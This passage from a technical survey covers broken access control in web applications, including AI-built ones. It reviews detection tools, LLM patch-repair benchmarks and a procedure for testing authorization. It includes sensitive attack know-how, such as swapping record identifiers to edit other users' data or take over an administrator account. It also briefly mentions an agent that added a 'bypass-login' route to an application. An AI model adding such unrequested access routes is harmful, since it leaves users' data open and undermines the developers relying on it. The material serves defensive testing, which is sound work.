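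Next, MOCGuard finds every database operation on those tables that uses a value from the request. For each one, it looks for an owner filter in the SQL, or for Java code that compares the record's owner with the logged-in user. The user's identity must come from a source the caller can't control. If neither check is present, MOCGuard reports a flaw.

The tool made 180 reports across 30 open-source applications and seven from a large technology company. The researchers confirmed 161 with working attacks, a precision of 89.4%. All 19 false alarms came from queries that read data anyone was allowed to see. For instance, only the seller in an online shop may change a product's price, but every customer may see it. The schema records who owns the product but not who may read it. All 82 reports about creating, changing or deleting records were correct.

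MOCGuard's code analysis is built on CodeQL, which found none of the 30 flaws that BAC-Bench uses to test detection. The two results come from different applications and languages, but they suggest that CodeQL's standard rules fail because they lack information about ownership, rather than because CodeQL can't trace the code.

An older method, MACE, compares similar operations and reports those that lack a check the others have. A Java version by Liu, Shi and colleagues found only 47 of the 161 flaws. The method depends on developers getting most checks right, so it can't find a check that is missing everywhere. That limitation could be serious for AI-built applications, where an assistant may repeat the same omission in every handler.

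MOCGuard's recall is unknown because the comparison included only flaws that it or MACE had found. MOCGuard looks for data owned by individual users, but in the project tracker the owner is a company, which has no password. The method would therefore have to be adapted to check tenant isolation.

*BACGUARD* (2026) uses ownership in the database differently, looking it up while the application runs in order to block requests for other people's records.

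### Testing the running application from two accounts

A tester can avoid much of this inference by using the application. For the tracker, the tester records a request from an Ash user opening one of Ash's tasks, then sends the same request while logged in as a Birch user. If the response includes the task, the tracker has failed to keep the tenants apart, regardless of where the check should have been. The tester needs a working copy of the application, suitable accounts and realistic data, and the test covers only the routes it reaches.

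*BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) automated a version of this for PHP applications. The tool logs in with an account for each role, explores the pages, fills in forms and records the requests. It then sends administrators' requests from ordinary accounts, which tests function-level authorization. To test object-level authorization, it replaces identifiers in requests that a role is allowed to make. A language model chooses which values to replace, so the tool doesn't waste time changing names or quantities.

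The server's reply doesn't always show whether an attack worked. In one WordPress plugin, the server reported success even when the identifier didn't exist and nothing had changed. BACFuzz therefore records the SQL commands that the application sends to its database. It treats the result as a possible flaw if a replaced identifier selects the record in a command that changes data, and that identifier never appeared on the pages shown to the role being tested. BACFuzz repeats the attack with other values before reporting the flaw.

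Across 20 applications, BACFuzz found 16 of 17 known flaws and 26 new ones that the developers hadn't yet confirmed. It missed a flaw in PrestaShop, an online shop system, because the application converted the submitted name into a number before querying the database. Some false alarms came from coincidences, such as an unrelated query containing the same number.

BACFuzz's largest gap is that it checks only commands that change data, so it would miss the original invoice bug, which only reads data. Reads made up 82 of FLINT's 112 flaws. BACFuzz also groups what it learns by role, so it would not distinguish between two customers with the same role at different companies unless the tester set them up as separate roles.

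Source reading and live testing can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. ABSENTIA's reports describe requests that should fail, so a tester with accounts at two companies could send them and see whether they do. This would probably settle many of the 77 reports faster than reading the code, but not those about data that the two companies may have agreed to share.

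## Fixing the flaw without locking out legitimate users

A team that finds a missing owner check can ask an AI system to add one. The new check may fail to stop the attack, or it may stop the attack but also block legitimate users.

### Two conditions for a repair

Liu and colleagues use Vuln(W) and Over(W), the sets of wrongly allowed and wrongly denied requests, to define a correct repair. Let Q_d be the requests that exploit a reported flaw d, and let W′ be the application after the patch. The patch must meet two conditions:

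- Closure: W′ denies every request in Q_d.
- Preservation: Over(W′) ⊆ Over(W), which means that the patch doesn't newly deny any legitimate request.

The paper also defines preservation with a formula that requires W′ to allow every request W allowed. The formula can't be right as printed, because W also allowed the attack. It must be limited to requests that the intended policy allows.

Suppose everyone at a firm may read that firm's invoices, but the invoice handler returns any invoice to anyone who has logged in. An assistant might repair it like this:

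```python
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE id = ? AND created_by = ?",
        [number, current_user.id])
```

The table compares this patch with one that filters by the firm's account.

| Who asks for invoice 41 | Intended policy | Original handler | Filter on `created_by` | Filter on `account_id` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant who entered it | allow | allow | allow | allow |
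| A colleague at the same firm | allow | allow | deny | allow |
| A customer from another firm | deny | allow | deny | deny |

The `created_by` filter meets the closure condition because it blocks the other firm's customer, but it fails preservation because the colleague has lost access. A tester who tried only the attack would accept this patch, as would a tester who also checked that the first accountant could still open the invoice.

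Closure covers only the reported flaw. If an export route leaks the same invoices but isn't mentioned in the report, a patch can meet both conditions without fixing that route.

### Repairing 46 known flaws

Liu and colleagues built BAC-Bench to evaluate repairs, using 46 real flaws in six open-source web applications, including the medical records system OpenEMR and the note-taking application Usememos. Each flaw comes with two test programs. One carries out the attack and checks whether it exposed or changed the victim's data. The other checks that a legitimate user can still use the affected feature. A patch counts as effective only if it applies to the code, compiles where necessary, stops the attack and passes the functional tests.

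Eight models and two coding agents each tried to repair every flaw three times, without network access. They received the flaw's public description and written steps for exploiting it, but no attack code. In the simplest setup, a model also received the source files that the official patch had changed, and wrote a patch in a single reply. The models repaired 37.68% of the flaws on average, from 26.09% for MiMo-V2.5 Pro to 60.87% for GPT-5.5.

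Many of these failures came from how the patch was formatted, not from its permission logic. A patch has to state how many old and new lines each block of changes contains, and Git, the tool that applies it, rejects a block whose counts are wrong. Qwen3.7-Max wrote a plausible permission check for OpenEMR but declared 8 old lines and 13 new ones, when the block contained 9 and 16. More than a third of all single-reply patches failed to apply. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest success rate, with only 42.03% of its patches applying.

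Liu and colleagues then added two small programs, which they call scaffolds:

- Apply-Feedback tries to apply the patch and sends any error message back to the model, which can revise the patch up to five times.
- Navigate-and-Locate replaces the preselected files with a list of everything in the repository. The model can ask to read files over as many as ten turns before it writes the patch.

The table shows averages for the eight models.

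| Setup | Patch applied | Stopped the attack | Passed functional tests | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 62.50% | 42.75% | 49.46% | 37.68% |
| With Apply-Feedback | 96.11% | 56.88% | 77.45% | 51.18% |
| With both scaffolds | 93.39% | 72.37% | 78.35% | 66.03% |

Seven of the eight models did better with Navigate-and-Locate, even though they no longer had the preselected files to show them where the official repair was. Those files could leave out code the models needed. For example, Kimi K2.7-Code tried to repair a flaw in XWiki, a knowledge management system, by checking whether an account's `disabled` property was set. XWiki has no such property and instead records the account's state in one called `active`, defined in a file the model hadn't seen.

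The coding agents already read files and react to errors on their own. Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, scored highest of the ten systems, at 78.99%, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, reached 76.81%. With both scaffolds, error messages and file access, the bare Opus 4.8 model improved from 30.43% to 75.36%, so the scaffolds account for nearly all of Claude Code's advantage over it. The remaining gap is smaller than the variation between Claude Code's three runs, which ranged from 71.74% to 84.78%.

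### Where the failing patches went wrong

Across all setups, 2,735 patches applied and compiled, and 810 of those failed at least one test. Of the 810, 588 kept the legitimate functions working but didn't stop the attack. Another 169 stopped the attack but broke a legitimate function, and the remaining 53 failed both tests.

A team that tested only whether the attack still worked would have accepted 2,094 of the patches, and about one in twelve of those would have broken something. The real share may be higher, because a patch must keep every legitimate request working and tests can try only some of them. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) found a similar problem with a different kind of flaw, in applications that contain a language model. Between 11.3% and 24.8% of the failed repairs in that study fixed the security problem but broke normal functions.

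To find out why patches fail, Liu and colleagues asked four questions about each one. The examples in the table are for the invoicing service. The last column shows how many of the 810 failing patches failed each question, and a patch can fail more than one.

| Question | Name in the paper | Example of a failure | Share of failing patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the check decide? | Content | It admits only the person who entered the invoice | 79% |
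| How is the check built? | Mechanism | It calls the application's permission function with the wrong name | 61% |
| Which vulnerable operations does it cover? | Coverage | It protects viewing an invoice but not deleting one | 36% |
| Where does the check sit? | Position | It is in code that the request never runs | 20% |

Models usually put the authorization check in a sensible place but had more trouble getting the rule right. Failed patches differed most clearly in whether they covered every vulnerable operation. Of the patches that kept legitimate functions working but didn't stop the attack, 46% missed at least one vulnerable operation, compared with 9% of those that stopped the attack but broke a legitimate function. The over-restrictive patches mostly reached the right code but applied the wrong rule or built the check badly.

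The 79% figure may be somewhat too high. Under the paper's definition, a patch has correct content only if it blocks unauthorized access and preserves legitimate functions, so a patch that failed a test for another reason could count as a content failure. A language model assigned the labels, and three doctoral students in cybersecurity relabelled 108 of the patches. Their majority verdict matched the model's labels in 96.3% of judgments, but agreement was lowest on content, at 92.6%.

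One failing patch came from DeepSeek-V4 Pro, which tried to repair a flaw that let Usememos users edit each other's notes. In simplified form, it added this function:

```go
func (p MemoPatch) Validate(user *User, memo *Memo) error {
    if !user.IsAdmin() && memo.CreatorID != user.ID {
        return ErrPermissionDenied
    }
    return nil
}
```

The function allows only a note's author or an administrator to edit the note. This rule is sensible, but the handler that saves edited notes never calls the function, so the attack still works.

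Another of DeepSeek's patches failed because part of the policy was outside the code it changed. The patch correctly made an OpenEMR report page check for a permission, but OpenEMR's configuration still gave that permission to front-office and accounting staff, who weren't supposed to have it. The official patch also removed the permission from both groups.

Since the rule is the most common problem, it may help to have an agent write it down before changing any code. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that does this. One agent lists the requests that the patch must block and those that must keep working, and others check the finished patch against both lists. The test used PatchEval, a set of 230 known flaws, and gave the system a description of each flaw but no working attack. Averaged across the same three models, EviRepair resolved 79.13% of the flaws, compared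 with 71.89% for OpenCode and 70.00% for Codex. Its largest gains were on authorization flaws.

The lists may not be the only cause of the improvement, because EviRepair also uses separate agents to reproduce the flaw and review the evidence. Shi and colleagues didn't test a version with only the lists removed. EviRepair's advantage over OpenCode was also small with the strongest of the three models, resolving 89.13% of all the flaws compared with 87.83%.

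### When the model's patch was better

Liu and colleagues ran the official patches through the same tests, and five of the 46 failed. Two stopped the attack but locked out legitimate users, two left the attack working, and one left the attack working and also locked out legitimate users. For each of these five flaws, at least one model had written a patch that passed.

In one OpenEMR flaw, patients could reach other patients' appointments by changing a number in the request. The official patch looked for the requested appointment in the patient's own list, roughly like this:

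```php
$position = array_search($eid, $own_appointments);
if (!$position) {
    exit("error");
}
```

The PHP function `array_search` returns the position of the match, counting from 0, or `false` if there is none. The condition treats 0 as `false`, so patients got an error when they opened the first appointment in their list. OpenEMR's developers released the patch in August 2022 and didn't correct the mistake until August 2024. Gemini 3.5 Flash avoided it by looking up whose appointment it was and comparing that person with the logged-in patient.

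The official patch for another OpenEMR flaw stopped physicians from managing prescriptions. It checked for a permission named `prescriptions`, but the system stored that permission as `rx`. A user reported the problem about two months later, and the developers fixed it the next day. Several models used `rx` from the start. The corrected code had been public since 2023, so it may have been in their training data.

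That explanation doesn't work for the most striking case, in Apache InLong, a system for moving data between applications. In 2023 its developers fixed a flaw that let users delete other people's stream sources, the records that define where data comes from. They added permission checks to three operations but missed a fourth, `forceDelete`, which deletes all the sources of a given stream. Many of the models' patches also protected `forceDelete`, although the instructions didn't mention it.

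Liu and colleagues noticed the extra checks while comparing what the patches covered. They then confirmed with an attack that the official version was still vulnerable, more than three years after the original repair. InLong's developers fixed the flaw in June 2026. In the August advisory for it, *CVE-2026-63040*, Zhang (2026) warns that any logged-in user could delete all stream sources.

The advisory lists versions from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.4.0 as affected, but Liu and colleagues report a successful attack on version 1.6.0. If they are right, anyone running that version could wrongly conclude from the advisory that it is safe. The official CVE record, the Apache Software Foundation's *Missing authorization in StreamSource forceDelete*, lists the flaw under CWE-552, a category for exposed files and directories, so a count of authorization flaws by CWE number could miss it.

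These cases show that a team can't assume an official patch is correct, and that comparing it with several AI-written ones may reveal an operation the official patch missed. But they aren't evidence that models generally write better patches than maintainers. Each flaw had up to 78 attempts from the various models and setups, so it isn't surprising that at least one beat a faulty official patch. By the same tests, 41 of the 46 official patches were effective (89%), compared with 79% of Claude Code's.

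### Repairing a flaw that nobody has reported

Every system in Liu and colleagues' study started with a description of the flaw and steps for exploiting it. A developer who hasn't noticed a bug has neither. The 78.99% is therefore the success rate for repairing a known flaw, and it doesn't measure how well an agent can make an application safe.

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) tested newer agents on the harder task. They planted flaws in real open-source projects and told the agents what the system did and which attackers to expect, but not what kind of flaw to look for, where it was or how many places it affected. The agents had to stop the attacks and keep the existing functions working. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1% of attempts. It solved 79.2% of the 250 tasks at least once in four tries.

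Only 29 of the tasks concern access control, and that category includes problems such as path traversal, so the overall score is weak evidence about missing owner checks. Comparing the score with BAC-Bench for repair also can't show how much harder repair becomes without a description, because the flaws and models differ.

*SecProbe* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Agents had to find and repair flaws in 353 tasks, and none fully passed more than 30% of them. According to Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, the projects were AI-generated, which makes them more relevant to AI-written applications in one respect. The choice of models explains only part of the gap. GLM-5.3 had the highest pass rate in SecProbe and the lowest in CWE-bench, where it still succeeded in 42.0% of attempts. Many of the repairs in SecProbe were partial, raising a project's score without passing every check.

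A tool that searches a codebase could supply the missing description. For example, each ABSENTIA report describes a request that should fail, which is close to what Liu and colleagues gave their models. But more than half of the ABSENTIA reports that a reviewer checked were false alarms, whereas all 46 repair descriptions in BAC-Bench were of real flaws. An agent that trusted a false report about a shared ledger might add an owner filter and lock accountants out of each other's invoices. None of these studies tested whether agents would recognize a false report and leave the code alone, so a person should confirm that the request violates the intended policy before asking for a repair.

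## How to build a benchmark for authorization correctness

To measure authorization correctness, a tester has to run an application that an assistant built and check what each kind of user can do in it. Existing coding benchmarks do little of this. BaxBench, for example, mixes access control with other weaknesses and has no scenario that mentions tenants. The six-step procedure below uses the project tracker shared by Ash and Birch as its example.

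### 1. Write the policy as a table

Whether a request should be allowed depends on the intended policy, so the tester has to write that policy down before any assistant starts building. OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends recording it as an authorization matrix, in a file that people and programs can read, so that the tests take their expected results from it. The matrix lists features against roles and sometimes adds a third dimension for the data involved. Ownership and tenant isolation belong to that dimension, so a benchmark for them has to include it.

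Suppose the tracker has three types of record (tasks, people and comments) and the same rules apply to all of them:

| Role | Their own record | A colleague's record | Another company's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer | read, export | read, export | nothing |
| Member | create, read, edit, export | read, export | nothing |
| Manager | create, read, edit, export | create, read, edit, export | nothing |
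| Administrator | create, read, edit, delete, export | create, read, edit, delete, export | nothing |

Filling in a table exposes gaps that are easy to miss in prose. The four-sentence policy suggested earlier for the tracker didn't specify whether members may create tasks or delete tasks assigned to them. An assistant would have to guess, and a tester would have no basis for marking either guess wrong.

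Recording what a finished application allows can't replace this work, because the application may let in callers it should refuse. In *BACGUARD*, Ndebugre made a similar record to check the rules that a protective tool had inferred. He called each route as an anonymous visitor, a logged-in non-owner, the owner and an administrator, and noted the least privileged caller who succeeded. On seven routes, the application let in callers it should have refused. One route in Juice Shop, the deliberately insecure web shop, gave ordinary users 1,590 user records.

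The tester then chooses how much of the table to show the assistant. An assistant that sees the whole table only has to implement the rules correctly on every route, while one that sees only a product description has to infer the rules first. The two conditions need separate scores, and comparing them would show how much a written access policy helps, which is still unknown.

Stating the security requirements being tested may raise a model's score substantially. Farinha reports that, on a benchmark with hidden security tests, naming the weaknesses under test raised Claude Opus 4.5's rate of correct and secure code from 56.1% to 68.6%. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for AI agents and found that most never state the requirements they test.

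A benchmark that hides a rule must also give the model some clue to it, or the results measure luck. *SudoBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents carry out requests they should refuse, and pairs each authorized request with an unauthorized one. When the researchers removed the context that showed who was authorized, the two requests in a pair looked identical to the model. Models carried out both requests in 55.2% of pairs and neither in 34.4%, and handled both correctly in 5.8%.

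To find out which rules an assistant could reasonably infer, the tester can give the product description to several developers and ask them to fill in the table. If the developers disagree about a cell, the tester should either tell the assistant the rule for that cell or leave the cell out of the score.

Writing two policies for the same application also helps, one that lets members read their colleagues' tasks and one that lets them read only their own. An assistant that writes whichever pattern is most common will get one of them wrong. The tester can also add roles or exceptions while leaving the rest of the application unchanged. This would separate the effect of complicated permissions from the effect of a larger application, which the controlled builds described earlier could not do.

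### 2. Create users at two companies

The tracker needs ten accounts. Eight cover the four roles at both Ash and Birch, and the other two are a second member at each company, so that the tester can check whether two people with the same role can change each other's records. Every account needs a record of each type, including the viewers' accounts, which can't create records themselves.

Each assistant designs its own database, so the tester can't know in advance where to insert the test data. The specification should either define the table layout or require a set-up command that loads records from a file. The command should run only on the server, because a web route that loads data would itself be a security hole.

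The benchmark's tenants should also share some record numbers, so that a number alone doesn't identify a record. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) uses a synthetic benchmark for a tool that watches web traffic for unauthorized requests. That benchmark has three tenants with 100 users each and five documents per user, and it reuses document numbers across tenants.

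Suppose the assistant writes this query for opening a task:

```sql
SELECT * FROM tasks WHERE number = :number;
```

If Ash has tasks 1 and 2 and Birch has tasks 3 and 4, honest users always get the right task, and the mistake shows only when someone requests the number of another company's task. If both companies have a task 1, an honest user at Ash may try to open theirs and see Birch's instead. The specification has to include the rule that each company's tasks are numbered from 1, because otherwise most databases will give every task a different number.

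A few task numbers should exist at only one company. If only Birch has a task 9, a request for it from someone at Ash tests whether Ash can reach Birch's tasks. A request for task 1, which both companies have, doesn't test this, because a correct application returns Ash's own task.

### 3. Generate every combination

Each test request combines a role, a record type, an operation and a relation between the caller and the record. For the tracker, this gives

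4 roles × 3 record types × 5 operations × 3 relations = 180 requests

When a request creates a record, the relation depends on the owner specified in the request. A member who creates a task for a colleague enters that colleague as the assignee. A user at Ash who creates a task for another company, Birch, adds Birch's tenant number to the request.

The policy table gives the expected answer for every request:

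| Role | Should be allowed | Should be denied |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer | 12 | 33 |
| Member | 18 | 27 |
| Manager | 24 | 21 |
| Administrator | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 84 | 96 |

Of the 96 requests that the tracker should deny, 60 cross from one company to the other and 36 stay within a company.

A developer trying out the finished tracker usually has one account, often an administrator's, and one company's data. With no colleagues and no second company, this developer can make only 15 of the 180 requests, which are the five operations on their own records of each type. The policy allows all 15, so a tracker that checks only whether the caller has logged in would pass all these tests, even though it would wrongly allow 96 of the other 165 requests.

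A forbidden request can also fail for the wrong reason. If an edit lacks a required field, the application rejects it as malformed, and the tester may conclude that an ownership check blocked it when no such check exists. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri, 2026) reduces this risk in an extension of EvoMaster, a tool that generates tests for web APIs. The extension takes requests that succeeded and resends them with the same data as a different user. For the tracker, an Ash member's attempt to edit Birch's task should copy an edit that a Birch manager has just made successfully.

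The 180 requests are a minimum. The tester should also try each operation on each record type without logging in, which adds 15 requests. Sahin and colleagues describe a fault that only such requests reveal, in which an application checks credentials if a request contains them but accepts requests without any. The product-deletion code in the Tenzai builds had this fault.

Other requests should change values that the page normally fills in automatically. Dharmaadi and colleagues give an example from a WordPress shop plugin, whose page sends a `customer_id` of 0 to add a new customer. A shop manager who sent an existing account's number instead would edit that account rather than create one. The manager could replace an administrator's email address with their own and then reset the administrator's password.

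Finally, the tester should list the finished application's routes and inspect any that the specification doesn't mention. The generated requests wouldn't reach a route like `bypass-login`, which an agent added to one of the audited live applications.

### 4. Choose an oracle that checks the data

An oracle is the procedure that decides whether a test passed. The simplest one checks the status code, a number that a web server returns with each response. A 200 means success, 401 means the caller hasn't logged in, 403 means the caller lacks permission, and 404 means nothing was found. OWASP's sample test checks only this code and, according to a comment in the test, ignores the content of the response. It also always requests message 1, so it compares access between roles but not between owners.

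A status code can suggest that an unauthorized request succeeded when it failed, or that it failed when it succeeded. A 200 may accompany another company's task, the caller's own task or an empty page. Lin and colleagues gave every response in their benchmark a 200 status so that no tool could use the code to separate authorized from unauthorized requests. In a real employee management system that Dharmaadi and colleagues examined, an unauthorized request to delete a user produced only a redirect, with no clear message that the deletion had worked.

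A benchmark should also accept either 403 or 404 as a refusal, and separately count leaks about which records exist. If an application answers 403 for records the caller may not see and 404 for records that don't exist, an attacker can find out which record numbers are real. *AuthProbe* (2026), a testing tool by Barach, reports this difference as a low-severity finding and recommends answering 404 in both cases. The HTTP standard permits this, as Sahin and colleagues point out. But OWASP's sample is configured to expect a 403, so it would report the safer 404 as an error.

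Another common oracle sends the same request as the victim and as the attacker, then compares the two responses. If they are similar, it reports a flaw. This usually works for reads, because the stolen data appears in the response, but it often fails for writes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *BACScan*, show how it can fail in both directions:

- In WeBid, an auction system, Bob could change Alice's name by sending her user number. The application replied with Bob's own number and address, which didn't resemble the reply Alice got, so the oracle missed the flaw.
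- In SuperMarket, Bob tried to delete Alice's order and the application correctly stopped him. But it sent both of them the same redirect to the order page, so the oracle reported a flaw that didn't exist.

For flaws that change data, the oracle's rates of missed flaws and false alarms were both above 70% in their evaluation.

Liu and colleagues use a more reliable method in BAC-Bench for repair. To test reads, they put a long random string, called a marker, in the victim's record before the attack. If that exact string appears in the response to the attacker, the attacker has read the record, because nobody could have guessed the string. To test writes, they put a new marker in the attacker's request and check whether the application saved it in the database. When a legitimate user makes the request, the same checks should find the marker.

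| Operation | If the policy denies it | If the policy allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Read or export | The victim's marker must not appear in the response | The record's marker must appear in the response |
| Create or edit | The new marker must not be in the database | The new marker must be in the database |
| Delete | The record must still exist | The record must be gone |

The last column covers over-restriction that a status code would not reveal, such as a task page that loads successfully but is empty. Liu and colleagues wrote a test of legitimate use for each flaw because a project's own tests rarely cover the operations and roles involved.

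In simplified Python, a test that someone at Ash can't edit Birch's task might look like this:

```python
def test_edit_across_companies():
    before, after = new_marker(), new_marker()
    task = add_task(company="Birch", notes=before)
    try:
        ash_member.patch(task.url, {"notes": after})
        assert stored_notes(task) == before
        assert before in birch_manager.get(task.url).text
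    finally:
        remove(task)
```

The first `assert` checks the database, and the second opens the task as a manager at Birch. Liu and colleagues also make this second kind of check, which confirms what the victim sees. It is particularly useful when assistants design their own databases. For example, some applications delete a record by marking it as deleted, so the row is still in the database but no user can open it. If the tester can't tell which table to inspect, the remaining option is to copy the whole database before and after the request and search both copies for the markers.

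An export may compress or encode its text, so the test has to unpack the file before searching it for markers. Each sensitive field needs its own marker, because a test that marks only people's names will miss a leak that exposes only phone numbers. Marking each field also catches property-level failures. For background jobs, the tester can run the weekly summary and search the emails it produces for the other company's markers.

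Tests that change data can also interfere with one another. If one test deletes task 9, a later test that tries to read it will find nothing and may wrongly record that the application refused access. Liu and colleagues therefore make each destructive test create the records it needs and undo its changes before it ends, as the `finally` block does above. EvoMaster instead resets the database after every test. A reset is safer for AI-built applications because it also removes changes the tester didn't anticipate, such as log entries or notifications.

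The tests need to be checked too. Liu and colleagues confirmed that every attack worked and every legitimate-use test passed on the original vulnerable application. For the tracker, the tester can write three versions to run the tests on. A correct version should produce no errors, one that allows everything should produce 96, and one that refuses everything should produce 84.

### 5. Share a record, then withdraw access

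So far, the policy depends only on role and ownership, but people also share records. If a benchmark has no shared records, an assistant can score well by writing rules that would block legitimate users in practice.

*BACGUARD*, whose tool checks ownership before a request reaches the application, includes a small test of this. In its synthetic sharing cases, a rule that admitted only owners blocked three of five legitimate requests. BACGUARD's fuller rules blocked none, partly because they leave a request to the application when the database doesn't settle who may make it. Five invented cases can't show how often owner-only rules fail, but two real applications had the same problem:

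- In Kanboard, which manages projects, an administrator had shared a task with one user and not with another. The owner-only rule blocked the user who was supposed to have access.
- In crAPI, a practice application for vehicle owners, both the owner and the assigned mechanic may read a repair report. The database links each of them to the report in a different way, so a rule that followed only one of those links would have locked the other person out.

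Sahin and colleagues add forum moderators, who may delete other people's messages in one forum but not elsewhere, and guardians who share a child's records.

For the tracker, suppose a manager at Ash gives Hana, the freelancer, permission to read one task through her Birch account. The test sends these requests in order:

| Step | Request | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hana reads the task before Ash shares it | deny |
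| 2 | Hana reads the task after Ash shares it | allow |
| 3 | Hana edits the task | deny |
| 4 | Hana reads another Ash task | deny |
| 5 | Another Birch user reads the shared task | deny |
| 6 | Hana reads the task after Ash withdraws access | deny |
| 7 | An Ash member reads the task | allow |

Steps 1, 2 and 6 are the same request with different correct answers, so an application can't pass by applying a fixed rule. Step 3 checks that permission to read doesn't become permission to edit. Lin and colleagues include this distinction in their benchmark, along with requests from users who have lost access. Step 7 checks that the application doesn't respond to the withdrawal by removing everyone's access.

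Hana should stay logged in between steps 2 and 6. Some applications look up a user's permissions at login and keep using them, so a test that logs Hana in again would miss this fault. The tester should also try any download link that Hana obtained while she had access. The same sequence works for an employee who loses a role or leaves the company.

The specification has to define how sharing works, because an assistant can't be expected to come up with the same design as the tester. For example, it should define whether a manager shares a task with one person or a whole company.

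### 6. Score both kinds of error

The benchmark should report two error rates:

under-restriction rate = wrongly allowed requests / requests the policy denies

over-restriction rate = wrongly denied requests / requests the policy allows

Combining them into one accuracy score can be badly misleading, as four hypothetical versions of the tracker show.

| Version of the tracker | Wrongly allowed (of 96) | Wrongly denied (of 84) | Overall accuracy |
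|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everyone who has logged in | 96 | 0 | 47% |
| Refuses every request | 0 | 84 | 53% |
| Checks roles correctly, but limits everyone to their own records | 0 | 39 | 78% |
| Correct, except that exporting people has no tenant filter | 4 | 0 | 98% |

The last version is by far the most accurate, but it lets any user download the phone numbers of everyone at every customer company. The third leaks nothing but is nearly useless to a manager. Lin and colleagues' detection method has the same problem. It flagged every unauthorized request in the benchmark, but also 33.65% of the legitimate ones.

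The tester should report what share of the applications run and can complete basic tasks, then calculate the error rates among only those. A broken application leaks nothing, so including it would lower the under-restriction rate. The test for whether an application works should be narrow, such as the 15 requests an administrator makes on their own records. If it also required colleagues to read each other's tasks, it would discard applications that wrongly block colleagues, and the results would omit their over-restriction.

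The share of working applications also matters when comparing assistants, because an assistant that completes only the easiest projects may have low error rates among them. It therefore helps to also report the share of all attempts that produced a working application with no authorization errors.

### From routes to whole applications

Someone deciding whether to ship an application needs to know whether all of it is correct. Suppose an application has 40 routes, each has a 97.5% chance of being correct, and errors on different routes are independent. The chance that the whole application is correct is

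0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36

So only about 36% of such applications would have no authorization errors. If each route were correct 99% of the time, the share would be 67%. For 95% of applications to have no such errors, each route would need to be correct about 99.87% of the time.

Errors such as missing tenant filters probably aren't independent, and a shared query layer can make every route correct at once. If an average of 97.5% of routes are correct, each application might have exactly one faulty route out of 40, so none would be wholly correct, or 2.5% of applications might be wrong on every route and the rest wholly correct. The benchmark therefore has to measure the share of wholly correct applications directly.

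The calculation also can't be done in reverse from the audit of live applications. That audit happened to find no access-control flaw in 36% of them, but the applications had different numbers of routes and the auditors may have missed some flaws.

### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

An assistant may build a correct application once and a faulty one the next time. In BAC-Bench for repair, the best and worst of three runs differed by 8.69 percentage points on average for the eight models working without tools, according to Liu and colleagues. The tester should therefore have each assistant build every application several times and report three figures:

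- the average share of builds that are wholly correct, usually called pass@1
- the share of specifications for which at least one of k builds is correct, called pass@k
- the share for which all k builds are correct, called pass^k

For a customer who gets one build, pass@1 is the relevant figure. A high pass@k helps only if someone can tell which build is correct. The last two figures also change with the number of runs. When Duarte and colleagues ran ABSENTIA three times on each of eight cases, it found 62% of the flaws in all three runs. After two more runs, the share found in every run fell to 50%.

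Repeating a build doesn't make the benchmark more varied. In *BACGUARD*'s main test, the tool blocked all 150 attempts, which were five attack scenarios run 30 times each. Treating these as 150 separate attacks gives a 95% confidence interval of 98% to 100%. Counting only the five distinct scenarios gives 57% to 100% by the same method. Ndebugre points out that the narrower interval measures consistency, not how well the result applies elsewhere.

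The 180 requests to one tracker aren't independent, because a single missing filter can cause several errors. The confidence interval should therefore depend on the number of applications. If an assistant gets 12 of 20 applications wholly correct, its score is 60%, with an interval of about 39% to 78%. Narrowing this to five points either way would take about 370 applications. A small benchmark can reveal big differences between assistants, but it can't rank those with similar scores.

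### Leaked answers and AI judges

The answers may be in an assistant's training data. Duarte and colleagues limited this risk by using only flaws published in 2025 or later. The earliest was published on 3 July 2025, just after the June 2025 training cutoff documented for the model's family, although the researchers couldn't confirm the cutoff for the exact model. Liu and colleagues turned off network access during each repair and checked the logs afterwards. This stopped the models from looking up the official fix, but they could still reproduce it if it was in their training data.

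A benchmark of new applications can avoid published flaws. The tester should keep the policy table and tests private, store them outside the agent's environment, and occasionally replace some of the policies. The tester can preinstall any software packages the agent needs and leave the network off. The tester should also avoid account names such as `attacker`, which can reveal the answer. Lin and colleagues gave users and requests identifiers that didn't reveal which ones were attacks.

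Most of these scores don't need an AI judge, because a program can check whether a marker is present. A judge is useful if the tester also runs review agents on the finished applications. Paired scoring then requires someone to decide whether each report describes the real flaw and whether the agent still reports that flaw in a corrected version.

The tester should have a person repeat a sample of those decisions without seeing the judge's answers, as Duarte and colleagues did. High overall agreement isn't enough, because the remaining disagreements can still affect the main comparison. The AI system that judged whether ABSENTIA's reports were sound agreed with a person on 85% of a sample (a kappa of 0.70). But in that sample, the AI system confirmed 50% of the reports from the full version of ABSENTIA and 43% of those from a simpler version, while the person found almost no difference between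 the two.

A judge's decisions can match people's in most cases and still favour one of the systems being compared, so the tester should check them separately for each system.
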